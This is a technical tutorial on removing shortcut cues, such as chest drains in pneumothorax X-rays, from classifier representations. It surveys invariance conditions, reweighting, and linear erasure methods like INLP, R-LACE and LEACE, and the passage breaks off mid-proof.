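# Removing shortcut cues from a classifier's representation while keeping the target label

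## What a shortcut is and what it means for a representation to ignore it

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. It takes a shortcut when it relies on a cue that predicts the right category in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. Some defences edit the classifier's internal features, or train them differently, so that they contain the information the task needs but not the cue.

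One much-studied shortcut is the chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs. In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, and a network can score well by detecting the tube. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed often had no drain. The team then labelled the pneumothorax test images for drains and measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it (0.5 is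 guessing). The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

The weakness did not show in the overall figure because 80% of the pneumothorax patients in the test set had a drain, which means they were already being treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

High accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a shortcut. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand: 3,196 show a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), 1,423 show a chest tube, and 1,253 show both. A rule that predicted pneumothorax whenever it found a tube would be right on 89% of the X-rays but would miss 1,943 of the 3,196 that show a pneumothorax.

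A gap between subgroups does not prove that a network uses the drain, since treated pneumothoraces might be easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers more direct evidence: the network's confidence in the disease was higher when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained on a different collection and also found a gap, with 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a smaller gap in a newer medical image model, 0.840 against 0.812. Part of the difference between the studies is probably due to how they chose their comparison groups. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues compared pneumothoraces with drains to negatives without them, so the drain alone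 could separate the two, while Pedersen and colleagues divided the negatives by drain status as well. The automatic drain labels used by Pedersen and colleagues were also unreliable, missing a drain in three of the five images they inspected by eye.

### The basic terms

The earlier layers of a neural classifier turn the input into a list of numbers called the representation, or embedding, x. The last layer, called the head, is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of those numbers with a threshold. The classifier should predict the target label y, here pneumothorax, without using the nuisance attribute z, here the drain.

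Researchers find out what x contains by training a probe, a small classifier that takes x as its input, while keeping the network frozen. Pedersen and colleagues, for instance, attached 17 linear probes at successive depths of one image encoder. If a probe can predict z, then x contains information about z, but the head may not use it.

Crossing y with z gives four groups. The shortcut points to the right label in the two aligned groups (a collapsed lung with a drain, or neither) and to the wrong label in the two conflicting groups (a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of the four, and it can be far below the average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of birds with backgrounds so that most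 waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as y and gender as z, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks had fitted at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, so training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

A decorrelated test set can also reveal whether a classifier relies on the shortcut. In such a set, the label y and the cue z are statistically independent, so following the cue doesn't help the classifier on average.

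### Where the idea came from

Editing a representation to delete one attribute became prominent through work on language. A word embedding assigns each word a vector, and differences between vectors capture relations. For example, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the same arithmetic reproduces the stereotype in their title. They took ten pairs such as she–he and woman–man, computed the difference within each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among those differences. They then subtracted the component along this direction from every word that ought to be gender-neutral and rescaled the result to unit length. Afterward, "nurse" should be equally close to "he" and "she" but keep the rest of its meaning. They had no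 target label to protect, and judged success by whether the vectors still grouped related words and solved analogies.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, added a prediction target to the problem by training an encoder against an adversary so that its features would hide a chosen attribute and still predict y. In their analysis, hiding an attribute that is unrelated to y, such as the lighting in a photograph when y is the person's identity, does not hurt prediction and may help. But age and gender correlate with savings or credit ratings in the available data, so no encoder can be best at both hiding them and predicting y, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each aim. A shortcut belongs with these correlated attributes by definition, at least on the training data, because z predicts y there.

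*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term "shortcut learning" and used it to cover several older lines of work, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network classifies by position, so its accuracy drops to chance when the shapes move. Tests drawn from the same source as the training data can't reveal this problem, because rules based on position and shape give the same answers on those images.

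Shortcuts arise in two ways, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Some correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, while others come from how the data were collected, as when only the waterbird pictures bear a photographer's signature. The correlation between the drain and the disease is of the first kind because the drain is a treatment for the disease, so more data from the same hospitals would not remove it.

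### A two-feature example

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses a model with 100 features for the label and 100 for the nuisance attribute. The simplified model here has two features, which are enough to show the mechanism by hand.

Let y and z each be +1 or −1, equally often, and let them agree in 90% of cases. The representation has two coordinates:

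- x1 = y + noise
- x2 = z + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation 0.5. In the X-ray case, x1 would be a blurred view of the lung and x2 a blurred view of the tube.

A least-squares classifier chooses the weights that bring the weighted sum of x1 and x2 as close as possible to y, then predicts the sign of that sum. The weights depend on covariances. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they have no linear relation. Here x1 and x2 each have variance 1.25, and their covariance is 0.8. The covariance with y is 1 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. The least-squares weights are therefore 0.66 for x1 and 0.22 for x2, a ratio of 1 to 0.33.

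The classifier puts weight on x2 because x1 is noisy, and x2 agrees with y nine times in ten, so it helps average out the noise. If x1 had no noise, the weight on x2 would be zero.

In the aligned groups, both features move the weighted sum toward the correct side of zero. The sum lies 1.33 units on that side, with noise of 0.53, and the classifier is right 99.4% of the time. In the conflicting groups, x2 moves the sum toward the wrong side, which reduces the margin to 0.67 and accuracy to 89.9%.

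| Classifier | Aligned groups | Conflicting groups | Average, 90% agreement | Decorrelated test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on x1 and x2 | 99.4% | 89.9% | 98.5% | 94.7% |
| x1 alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

On data like the training data, the classifier with the shortcut wins. Anyone who chose between the two by average accuracy would pick it.

### The geometry of removal

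With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical, the data form four round clouds centred on the corners of a square. The two aligned clouds, at top right and bottom left, each hold 45% of the points, and the two conflicting clouds, at the other corners, each hold 5%. The data as a whole therefore stretch along the rising diagonal.

A projection flattens a set of points much as sunlight flattens an object into a shadow. The direction of the rays is the kernel. Two points that differ only along this direction land in the same place, so the projection deletes that difference. The surface the shadow falls on is the range. When the sun is directly overhead and the ground is level, the range is perpendicular to the kernel. If the unit vector u points along the kernel, this perpendicular projection sends x to x − (x·u)u, which is the subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to their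 word vectors. When the sun is at a slant, the projection is oblique. It still deletes any difference along the rays, but the points land elsewhere.

In the example, a projection with a vertical kernel and a horizontal range removes x2 and leaves x1 unchanged. A real network has no coordinate labeled "tube", so an engineer has to estimate the direction from data. The obvious estimate is the covariance of x with z, which here is (0.8, 1). This vector is far from vertical because x1 also correlates with z through y.

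Whitening rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The cloud of points has a standard deviation of 1.43 along the rising diagonal and 0.67 across it. Dividing the coordinate along each of these directions by its standard deviation gives the cloud the same spread in every direction. Whitening also changes which directions are perpendicular, so a perpendicular projection in whitened coordinates is generally oblique in the original coordinates.

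### Three goals that are easy to confuse

"The representation ignores the drain" can mean three things. Under global invariance, x is independent of z over the whole population, so predicting from x whether there was a drain is no more accurate than guessing from the base rate. Within-label invariance requires independence only among examples with the same y, so x carries no information about the drain among examples with a collapsed lung, or among those without one. The third goal leaves x unchanged and requires that the head not use z, even though a probe could still recover z from x.

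*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) applies the first two conditions to a classifier's predictions and links them to the fairness literature, where global independence is called demographic parity and independence given the label is called equalized odds. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one can discard more information than necessary.

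The two-feature example shows why. Given y, x1 contains only noise, so it satisfies within-label invariance. But it fails global invariance. When z is +1, y is usually +1 too, so x1 averages 0.8; when z is −1, it averages −0.8. A probe given only x1, with no view of the tube, would guess z correctly 88% of the time. To meet the global condition, an engineer would have to degrade x1, even though it is related to z only because it predicts y.

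He and colleagues prove a general version for linear methods. Their condition, linear guardedness, holds when no linear classifier can predict z from x better than a constant guess. For a two-valued z, this means the average representation is the same in both groups. If y and z are associated, linear guardedness cannot hold both globally and within each label unless the representation loses all its linear signal about y. Guardedness within each label means that a linear score's average depends only on y. If that average differs between labels, it also differs between the two groups of z, because they contain different proportions of positive labels, and global guardedness rules out that difference.

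Evidence that errors often come from the head supports the third goal. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on bird images in which background and label agreed 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8%, but it rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network had therefore learned the bird features, but its head gave the background too much weight. They correct this by retraining only the last layer on a small set of images in which the correlation does not hold.

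Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, reach a similar conclusion for chest drains. Their standard classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on aligned cases and 0.226 on conflicting ones, far worse than guessing. They then adjusted its scores separately for images with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both, and afterward both AUROCs were 0.73. This adjustment uses only the finished score and the drain status, so the evidence about the lung must already have been in the score. The fall from 0.995 also roughly indicates how much of the classifier's apparent skill came from the drain. A practical drawback is that the method needs the drain status of every new patient.

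Repairing the head cannot supply features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images that placed a handwritten digit, the shortcut, above a picture of the real target. They could usually recover the target from the representation with high accuracy, even in some cases where the network's own worst-group accuracy was 0%. The exception was when the digit predicted the label perfectly and the target, a car or a truck, was much harder to learn. Repairing the head also leaves z in the representation, so a new head trained later on data with the same correlation is likely to rely on the shortcut again.

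## Choosing the attribute to remove and the kind of independence to ask for

Someone has to identify a nuisance attribute before it can be removed. A radiologist found the chest drains by reviewing a trained network's mistakes. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find candidates before training. Its tool, G-AUDIT, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, gives two scores to each attribute recorded with the examples, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph.

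- **Utility** is the amount that knowing z reduces uncertainty about y. The measure is mutual information, I(z; y) = H(y) − H(y | z), where H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. After scaling, 0 means that z is no help in guessing y and 1 means that z settles it.
- **Detectability** is how well a network can recover z from the input. The team trains a network to guess z, collects its guesses on examples held out of its training, and computes the mutual information between the guesses and the true values.

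An attribute is a risk only if it strongly predicts the label and is easy to detect in the input. A hospital code may predict the disease, but it cannot mislead an image classifier if it leaves no trace in the image. Using a visible watermark that is unrelated to the disease would not improve the classifier's predictions.

The team applied the audit to 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, with malignant or benign as the target label.

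| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the photograph rather than the patient. Image height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The network could recover the original dimensions even though the team had resized every image to the same size, so the cameras must leave other traces in the images.

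A utility of 0.05 is small, about what a two-valued cue would score if it agreed with an evenly split label 63% of the time. To test the effect of such a cue, Drenkow and colleagues inserted an artificial marker into the images and varied how often it agreed with the label. They then tested the resulting classifiers on images where the marker always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities in the table, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. Real attributes should lower it less, because the marker was perfectly visible and the test completely reversed the correlation.

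*Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version of the method, supports the scores with evidence from hundreds of models trained on datasets containing inserted artefacts. The screening found even nearly imperceptible artefacts.

The audit can only score attributes that someone has recorded. Rulers laid beside suspicious moles are a well-known shortcut in skin images, but the metadata for these photographs did not list them, so they could not appear in the table. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that their audit would have caught the chest drains automatically, but it would have done so only if someone had labelled the drains first.

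The attribute to remove is not always the most obvious one. In medical notes labelled for stigmatizing language, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. Specialty was associated with both, since all the obstetrics patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. Erasing only race and sex could therefore leave the stronger cue in place.

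### When the cue is part of the biology

An expert has to decide which attributes a classifier may use, because a real feature of the disease would score high on both measures, just as a nuisance attribute would.

The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) summarizes a study by Muhammad Dawood and colleagues that shows how hard this choice can be. The team used more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer to examine deep-learning models that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA, and the models used signs of MSI to predict BRAF mutations. Accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as MSI-positive tumours.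 For some molecular features the models scored just over 80%, against about 75% for tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess.

MSI is a property of the tumour rather than an artefact of the scanner, and its association with BRAF may well persist from one hospital to the next. Whether it counts as a nuisance depends on how the classifier will be used. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the study's warning that confusing MSI with BRAF would misguide treatment choices. A doctor choosing a drug therefore needs evidence about BRAF beyond what MSI implies. A laboratory deciding which samples to test first, however, can use any cue that raises the odds of finding a BRAF mutation, and the researchers accept this kind of triage as legitimate.

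The fall in accuracy within subgroups also doesn't show whether the images contain a BRAF signal separate from MSI. If they don't, erasing MSI would leave a classifier with little information for predicting BRAF status.

### How the causal story picks the condition

The next choice is between global and within-label invariance. Veitch and colleagues derive this choice from a more basic requirement, counterfactual invariance. Let x(z) be the features an example would have if its nuisance attribute were z and everything else stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(x(z)) = f(x(z′)) for all z and z′. For instance, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review should not change the predicted star rating.

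Ordinary data contain only one version of each example, so nobody can check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for a statistical pattern that every invariant predictor must show. An invariant predictor can use only the part of x that z does not influence, and how that part relates to z depends on the process that generated the data.

Suppose the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the text of the review. The part of x that z does not influence is then related to z only through y. Once y is known, z gives no further information about that part, so the predictions must satisfy within-label invariance. The feature x1 in the earlier two-feature example behaves this way.

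Now suppose the features cause the label, as when readers see a product review and vote on whether it was helpful. Let z be the review's sentiment. Sentiment and helpfulness may be confounded by an unobserved common cause. For example, people who buy books might write warmer reviews and also give more helpful votes. The part of the text that sentiment does not influence is then independent of sentiment over the whole population, so the right condition is global invariance.

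Within-label invariance would be wrong here, because fixing an effect can create an association between its causes. For example, injury and disease can each kill a patient, so among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had the disease, even if the two are unrelated in general. Similarly, among reviews that readers found helpful, good writing and sentiment can be correlated even though they are independent overall. Penalizing that correlation would make the classifier discard evidence of good writing.

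The answer changes again under selection, which occurs when y and z both affect which examples enter the dataset. For example, if a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict quality within the dataset.

| Causal direction | Source of the association between y and z | Condition an invariant predictor meets |
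|---|---|---|
| Label causes features | Confounding, selection or both | Within-label invariance |
| Features cause label | Confounding, no selection | Global invariance |
| Features cause label | Selection, no confounding, and a purely spurious association | Within-label invariance |
| Features cause label | Confounding and selection together | The theorem supplies none |

"Purely spurious" means that, once z is known, the part of x that z does not influence contains all the information in x about y.

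Veitch and colleagues enforce a condition by adding a penalty to the training objective. They use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. For global invariance, they compare predictions between the two values of z. For within-label invariance, they do so separately for each label.

Their experiments on text support matching the independence condition to the causal direction. In one, they altered common words such as "the" to encode z in reviews whose label caused the text. Reversing the encoding changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases under the within-label penalty. The best rate under the global penalty was 2.8%, and strong global penalties badly reduced accuracy. In a second experiment with the same causal direction, y was whether the product was clothing and z was the review's sentiment. The global penalty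 made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

The causal direction is not always obvious. If the label on an X-ray comes from a later scan or an operation, the disease caused both the label and the image. If it comes from a radiologist's report on that same X-ray, the image arguably caused the label. Drenkow and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with their medical notes. They measured detectability both within labels and overall, and found fairly small differences. Running both versions is an easy way to learn whether the causal direction matters for a given dataset.

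Chest drains mostly fit the case in which the label causes the features. But doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, so even among patients with the disease, the drain is related to how the lung looks. Strict within-label invariance would therefore discard some information about the size of the collapse. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method removes more than it needs to when z and the harmless part of x have a common cause of their own.

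Meeting the right condition also does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often a predictor's output would change if z changed. For example, suppose z is 0 or 1 and a hidden fair coin decides whether the output copies z or reverses it. The output is statistically independent of z, yet changing z always changes the output.

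A trained classifier has no obvious reason to learn such a rule, and in the text experiments the matching penalty reduced sensitivity to edits. But the proof shows that an independence test cannot replace a test on edited inputs when those are available, as they often are for text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite only the parts of a text that express the shortcut, such as the names and pronouns in a biography when the task is to predict the person's occupation.

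### Reweighting before penalizing

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, study the case where the label causes the features, and they change the data's weights before asking for independence. Each training example gets the weight

P(y)P(z) / P(y, z).

The numerator is how common the example's combination of y and z would be if the two were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the two-feature example, each aligned group holds 45% of the data and each conflicting group 5%, but each would hold 25% if y and z were independent. Aligned examples therefore get a weight of 0.56 and conflicting examples a weight of 5.

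In the weighted data y and z are independent, which removes the conflict between the two kinds of invariance. The average of x1, which depended on z only because of y, is now zero for both values of z. A penalty on the dependence between x and z therefore acts only on x2. Without the weights, the same penalty would also suppress x1 and needlessly reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Weighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but when data is limited, a few heavily weighted examples have a large influence and make the result unstable. The penalty, a weighted MMD on the representation, reduces this instability by ruling out classifiers that use z.

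Makar and colleagues tested the combination on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as y and the patient's sex as z. They sampled the training data so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. The table gives the mean AUROC over five runs, on test data with the same correlation and on test data without it.

| Training method | Same correlation | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
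| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Global penalty, no weights in training | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Within-label penalty, no weights in training | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Weights and global penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The within-label penalty is also correct in theory for this causal direction, but it did worse in practice. Makar and colleagues suspect that small training batches contain too few examples of each combination to estimate the penalty well. The standard network's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard error above 0.06, so the comparison with weighting alone is more informative.

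Reweighting depends on the data's causal structure as much as the penalty does. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, tested balanced data in four settings. In the favourable one, a network classified handwritten digits as small or large, and a strip of red or blue noise at the top of the image served as the shortcut. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy on a decorrelated test set from 38% to 84%, and a probe could no longer recover the strip's colour.

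Balancing failed when a second, unbalanced shortcut was present, with a worst-group accuracy of 56%. When the colour of the noise depended jointly on y and z, worst-group accuracy was 0%. The paper's analysis favours a within-label penalty in that setting.

When the features cause the label, Schrouff and colleagues advise against balancing before applying the global penalty. Balancing selects examples by y and z, and global invariance is no longer the right condition under that kind of selection. Makar and colleagues state that their results extend to this causal direction if the association is purely spurious. In the later analysis, however, balancing can still make performance stable, but the resulting classifier is not guaranteed to be the best stable one.

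### Choosing among several candidates

An audit may flag a dozen attributes, and balancing them all is rarely possible. Two binary attributes and a binary label form only eight combinations, but twelve attributes and the label form 8,192, many of which will be empty.

Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, use two tests to shorten the list of attributes, again for data in which the label causes the features. They first drop any attribute that is independent of y given all the other attributes. They then keep a remaining attribute only if the input still carries information about it once y and the other attributes are known. For example, a patient's sugar intake may predict diabetic eye disease, but a photograph of the retina may carry no information about sugar intake beyond what the disease and the other attributes provide, so a classifier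 cannot use it as a separate shortcut.

Independence tests work poorly on raw images, which have too many dimensions. Zheng and Makar first train a network to predict all the attributes from the image and then run the second test on its predictions. They tried this on bird photographs with twelve recorded attributes, of which only the background and an artificial camera blemish affected the image. The procedure identified both in all ten simulations, while tests on the raw images identified both in only one.

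This step complements G-AUDIT, which scores each attribute separately. In the skin data, year, height and width score almost the same and may all reflect one camera. If the camera model were recorded, these tests could show whether year, height and width still matter once it is accounted for.

Zheng and Makar then reweight and penalize as before, using versions of both steps that handle attributes and labels of any type. The gains can be modest. On retinal photographs with five grades of disease and an artificial blemish as z, their method reached an AUROC of 0.72 (standard error 0.026) when they reversed the correlation, compared with 0.69 for standard training.

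### A decision procedure

These results suggest the following order of work.

1. **Score the recorded attributes.** If z hardly predicts y, or a network cannot recover it from the input, leave it alone. A classifier may still perform worse for some patients, but removing z is unlikely to be the cure.
2. **Decide whether the classifier may use z.** If the association will persist wherever the classifier is used and the users accept reliance on it, remove nothing. If z reflects the disease itself, as MSI does, first check within subgroups that some other signal for y exists.
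3. **Count the examples in every combination of y and z.** If a combination that will occur in use is missing, collect more data. No method can learn from the existing data how to treat those cases.
4. **Establish the causal direction and the source of the association,** and read the condition from the table above. If the features cause the label and both confounding and selection are at work, no condition is known to be right, and better data collection is safer than a penalty.
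5. **Match the training to the condition.** When the label causes the features, reweight and then penalize dependence on z, or use a within-label penalty with batches that include every combination. When the features cause the label and z is merely confounded with it, apply the global penalty to the original data.

Training requires both y and z for every example, but the finished classifier does not need z. Datasets without labels for z require other methods.

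The theory requires only that every combination occur with nonzero probability, so it does not give a minimum count. Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped attribute values with fewer than 100 patients in their intensive-care data. That minimum is reasonable for an audit but does not guarantee enough data for training.

The number of images with a rare combination of label and attribute matters more than the total. Of the 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin, only 170 have a chest tube and no pneumothorax. Reweighting gives each of these a weight of 7.0, compared with 0.19 for an image with both a tube and a pneumothorax. The 1,423 images with a tube are then equivalent to about 243 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights). A random batch of 64 images would contain on average 0.6 images with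 a tube and no pneumothorax, too few for a within-label penalty. Adding 340 more such X-rays would raise the effective sample size from 243 to about 717.

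## Projecting out the direction that carries the nuisance attribute

The easiest way to remove a chosen attribute leaves the network unchanged. An engineer collects the representations x of some examples whose z is known, computes a matrix P from them, and then replaces every x with Px before it reaches the head. The engineer usually then retrains the head on the edited features. Only computing P requires labels for z, so the engineer can apply the same matrix to new X-rays without recording whether they show a chest drain.

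The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the kernel of P, the directions it deletes. They are all meant to achieve global linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict z better than a constant guess. Apart from one optional variant, none of them uses the target label y to choose what to delete.

### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed the simplest version. Average x over the examples with z = +1, average it again over those with z = −1, and call the difference between the two averages δ. Then delete the component of every x along δ:

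x → x − (x·δ / δ·δ) δ

After mean projection, both groups have the same average. In the earlier two-feature example, where x1 is a noisy copy of y and x2 is a noisy copy of z, the group averages are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), so mean projection deletes the direction (0.8, 1).

This is the perpendicular projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors, except that the direction comes from every labelled example instead of a few word pairs.

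### Iterative nullspace projection

An older method lets a classifier find the direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from the current features.
2. Delete the direction of its weight vector with a perpendicular projection, so that this classifier now gives every example the same score.
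3. Train a new classifier on the edited features, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the more common value of z.

Each round deletes one dimension if z has two values. In the optional variant, each round trains its classifier only on examples with one randomly chosen target label, which pushes the features toward guardedness within each label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, where z was whether a word is associated with men or women. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting z fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds with learned directions lowered it to 54.4%, while deleting ten directions taken from hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in the vectors.

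That conclusion did not hold up, because mean projection reached comparable guarding on the same task with a single direction. It also disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP scored better on a test of stereotyped associations, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues doubt that its extra rounds remove subtler traces of gender, because most of the additional effect appeared after linear guarding was already complete.

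INLP needs extra rounds because a classifier's weights usually point in a different direction from the difference between the groups. A good classifier for z gives less weight to a feature that duplicates another, even if the groups differ on it. In the two-feature example, the least-squares weights for predicting z are 0.22 on x1 and 0.66 on x2, so the first round deletes the direction (0.22, 0.66) instead of the group difference, (0.8, 1). A probe can still guess z correctly 81% of the time from the remaining score, x1 − 0.33x2. The second round deletes the only dimension left, which removes all the information the features held about y.

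Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of INLP rounds depends on the coordinates used for the features. In their example, the features are (s + an, n), where s and n are independent and the nuisance attribute z is the sign of s. Least-squares INLP stops after one round if a is zero and after two otherwise, although deleting one well-chosen direction is always enough to remove z.

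The same sensitivity appeared in a video network's features for photographs of hands, where z indicated whether a hand was touching something. Before erasure, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.822 on both the original features and a version remixed with an invertible matrix. After ten rounds of erasure, a newly trained probe averaged 0.665 on the original features and 0.776 on the remixed ones. The number of rounds is therefore poor evidence of how deeply a network has encoded a shortcut.

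### R-LACE

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaced the greedy rounds with a single optimization. A classifier with weights θ tries to predict z from Px, and P tries to make the best such classifier as bad as possible:

min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(zᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ)

P must be an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions, where the engineer chooses k. For squared error with k = 1, the exact solution is to remove the direction of the covariance between x and z. When z has two values, mean projection removes the same direction.

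They found no exact solution for logistic regression. The set of allowed projections is also hard to search, because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. Their method, R-LACE, enlarges the set to include all such averages. It then alternates between a gradient step that improves the classifier, a gradient step that changes the matrix P to raise the classifier's loss, and a correction that brings P back into the enlarged set.

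"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" compares R-LACE with INLP on short biographies, with the person's profession as the target label y and gender as the nuisance attribute z. The representations came from the language model BERT, reduced to 300 dimensions.

| Method | Dimensions deleted | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
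| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |

After R-LACE, a linear classifier predicted gender no better than always guessing the more common one, which would score 53.5%. Accuracy on profession fell by 0.3 points, compared with seven points for INLP, which had to remove about a hundred dimensions.

### Spectral attribute removal

An attribute such as the scanner model can have many values, which leaves more than one difference of means to delete. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, handle this case with spectral attribute removal (SAL). They encode z as a vector with one entry per value and compute the matrix of covariances between the features and those entries. They then factor this matrix with a singular value decomposition, which gives directions in x, ordered by how strongly they vary with z. SAL deletes the first k directions.

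When z has two values and the features average zero, there is only one such direction, and SAL is identical to mean projection. But when Shao and colleagues removed gender from GloVe vectors, deleting one direction did not change a linear classifier's accuracy, while deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. Their formula assumes that the features average zero. If the GloVe vectors did not, the first direction was probably their overall mean, so it is safer to subtract the mean before computing the covariances.

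SAL is fast and needs few labels. On a tweet sentiment classification task, SAL computed the projection in 0.37 seconds, while INLP took 100 minutes. The nuisance attribute was the tweet's dialect, either African American or Standard American English. In the most skewed training set, 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones were in African American English.

On a test set balanced for both attributes, INLP reduced accuracy on this task from 72% to 52%, close to chance, while SAL with two directions kept it at 72%. SAL also reduced the gap between the two groups in the share of positive tweets classified correctly, from 0.40 to 0.18. When only 5,000 of the 100,000 training tweets had labels for z, SAL's accuracy was still 71%.

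In their own version of this experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues had found that INLP lost more accuracy as the correlation grew. Accuracy fell from 76% to 75% when z was unrelated to sentiment, but from 84% to 67% in the skewed case. Some of the larger drop comes from losing the shortcut, since accuracy before erasure rose with the correlation, which suggests that it was also present in the test tweets. Losing the shortcut does not explain the collapse on balanced data.

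### Why zero covariance is enough

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) calls a representation x linearly guarded against the nuisance attribute z if no linear predictor b + w·x of z achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant. This must hold for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, including squared error and the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression. The paper proves that x is linearly guarded exactly when every feature has zero covariance with z.

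In the proof for a two-valued z, let z be 0 or 1, let p be the share of examples with z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the averages of x over the examples with z = 1 and z = 0.
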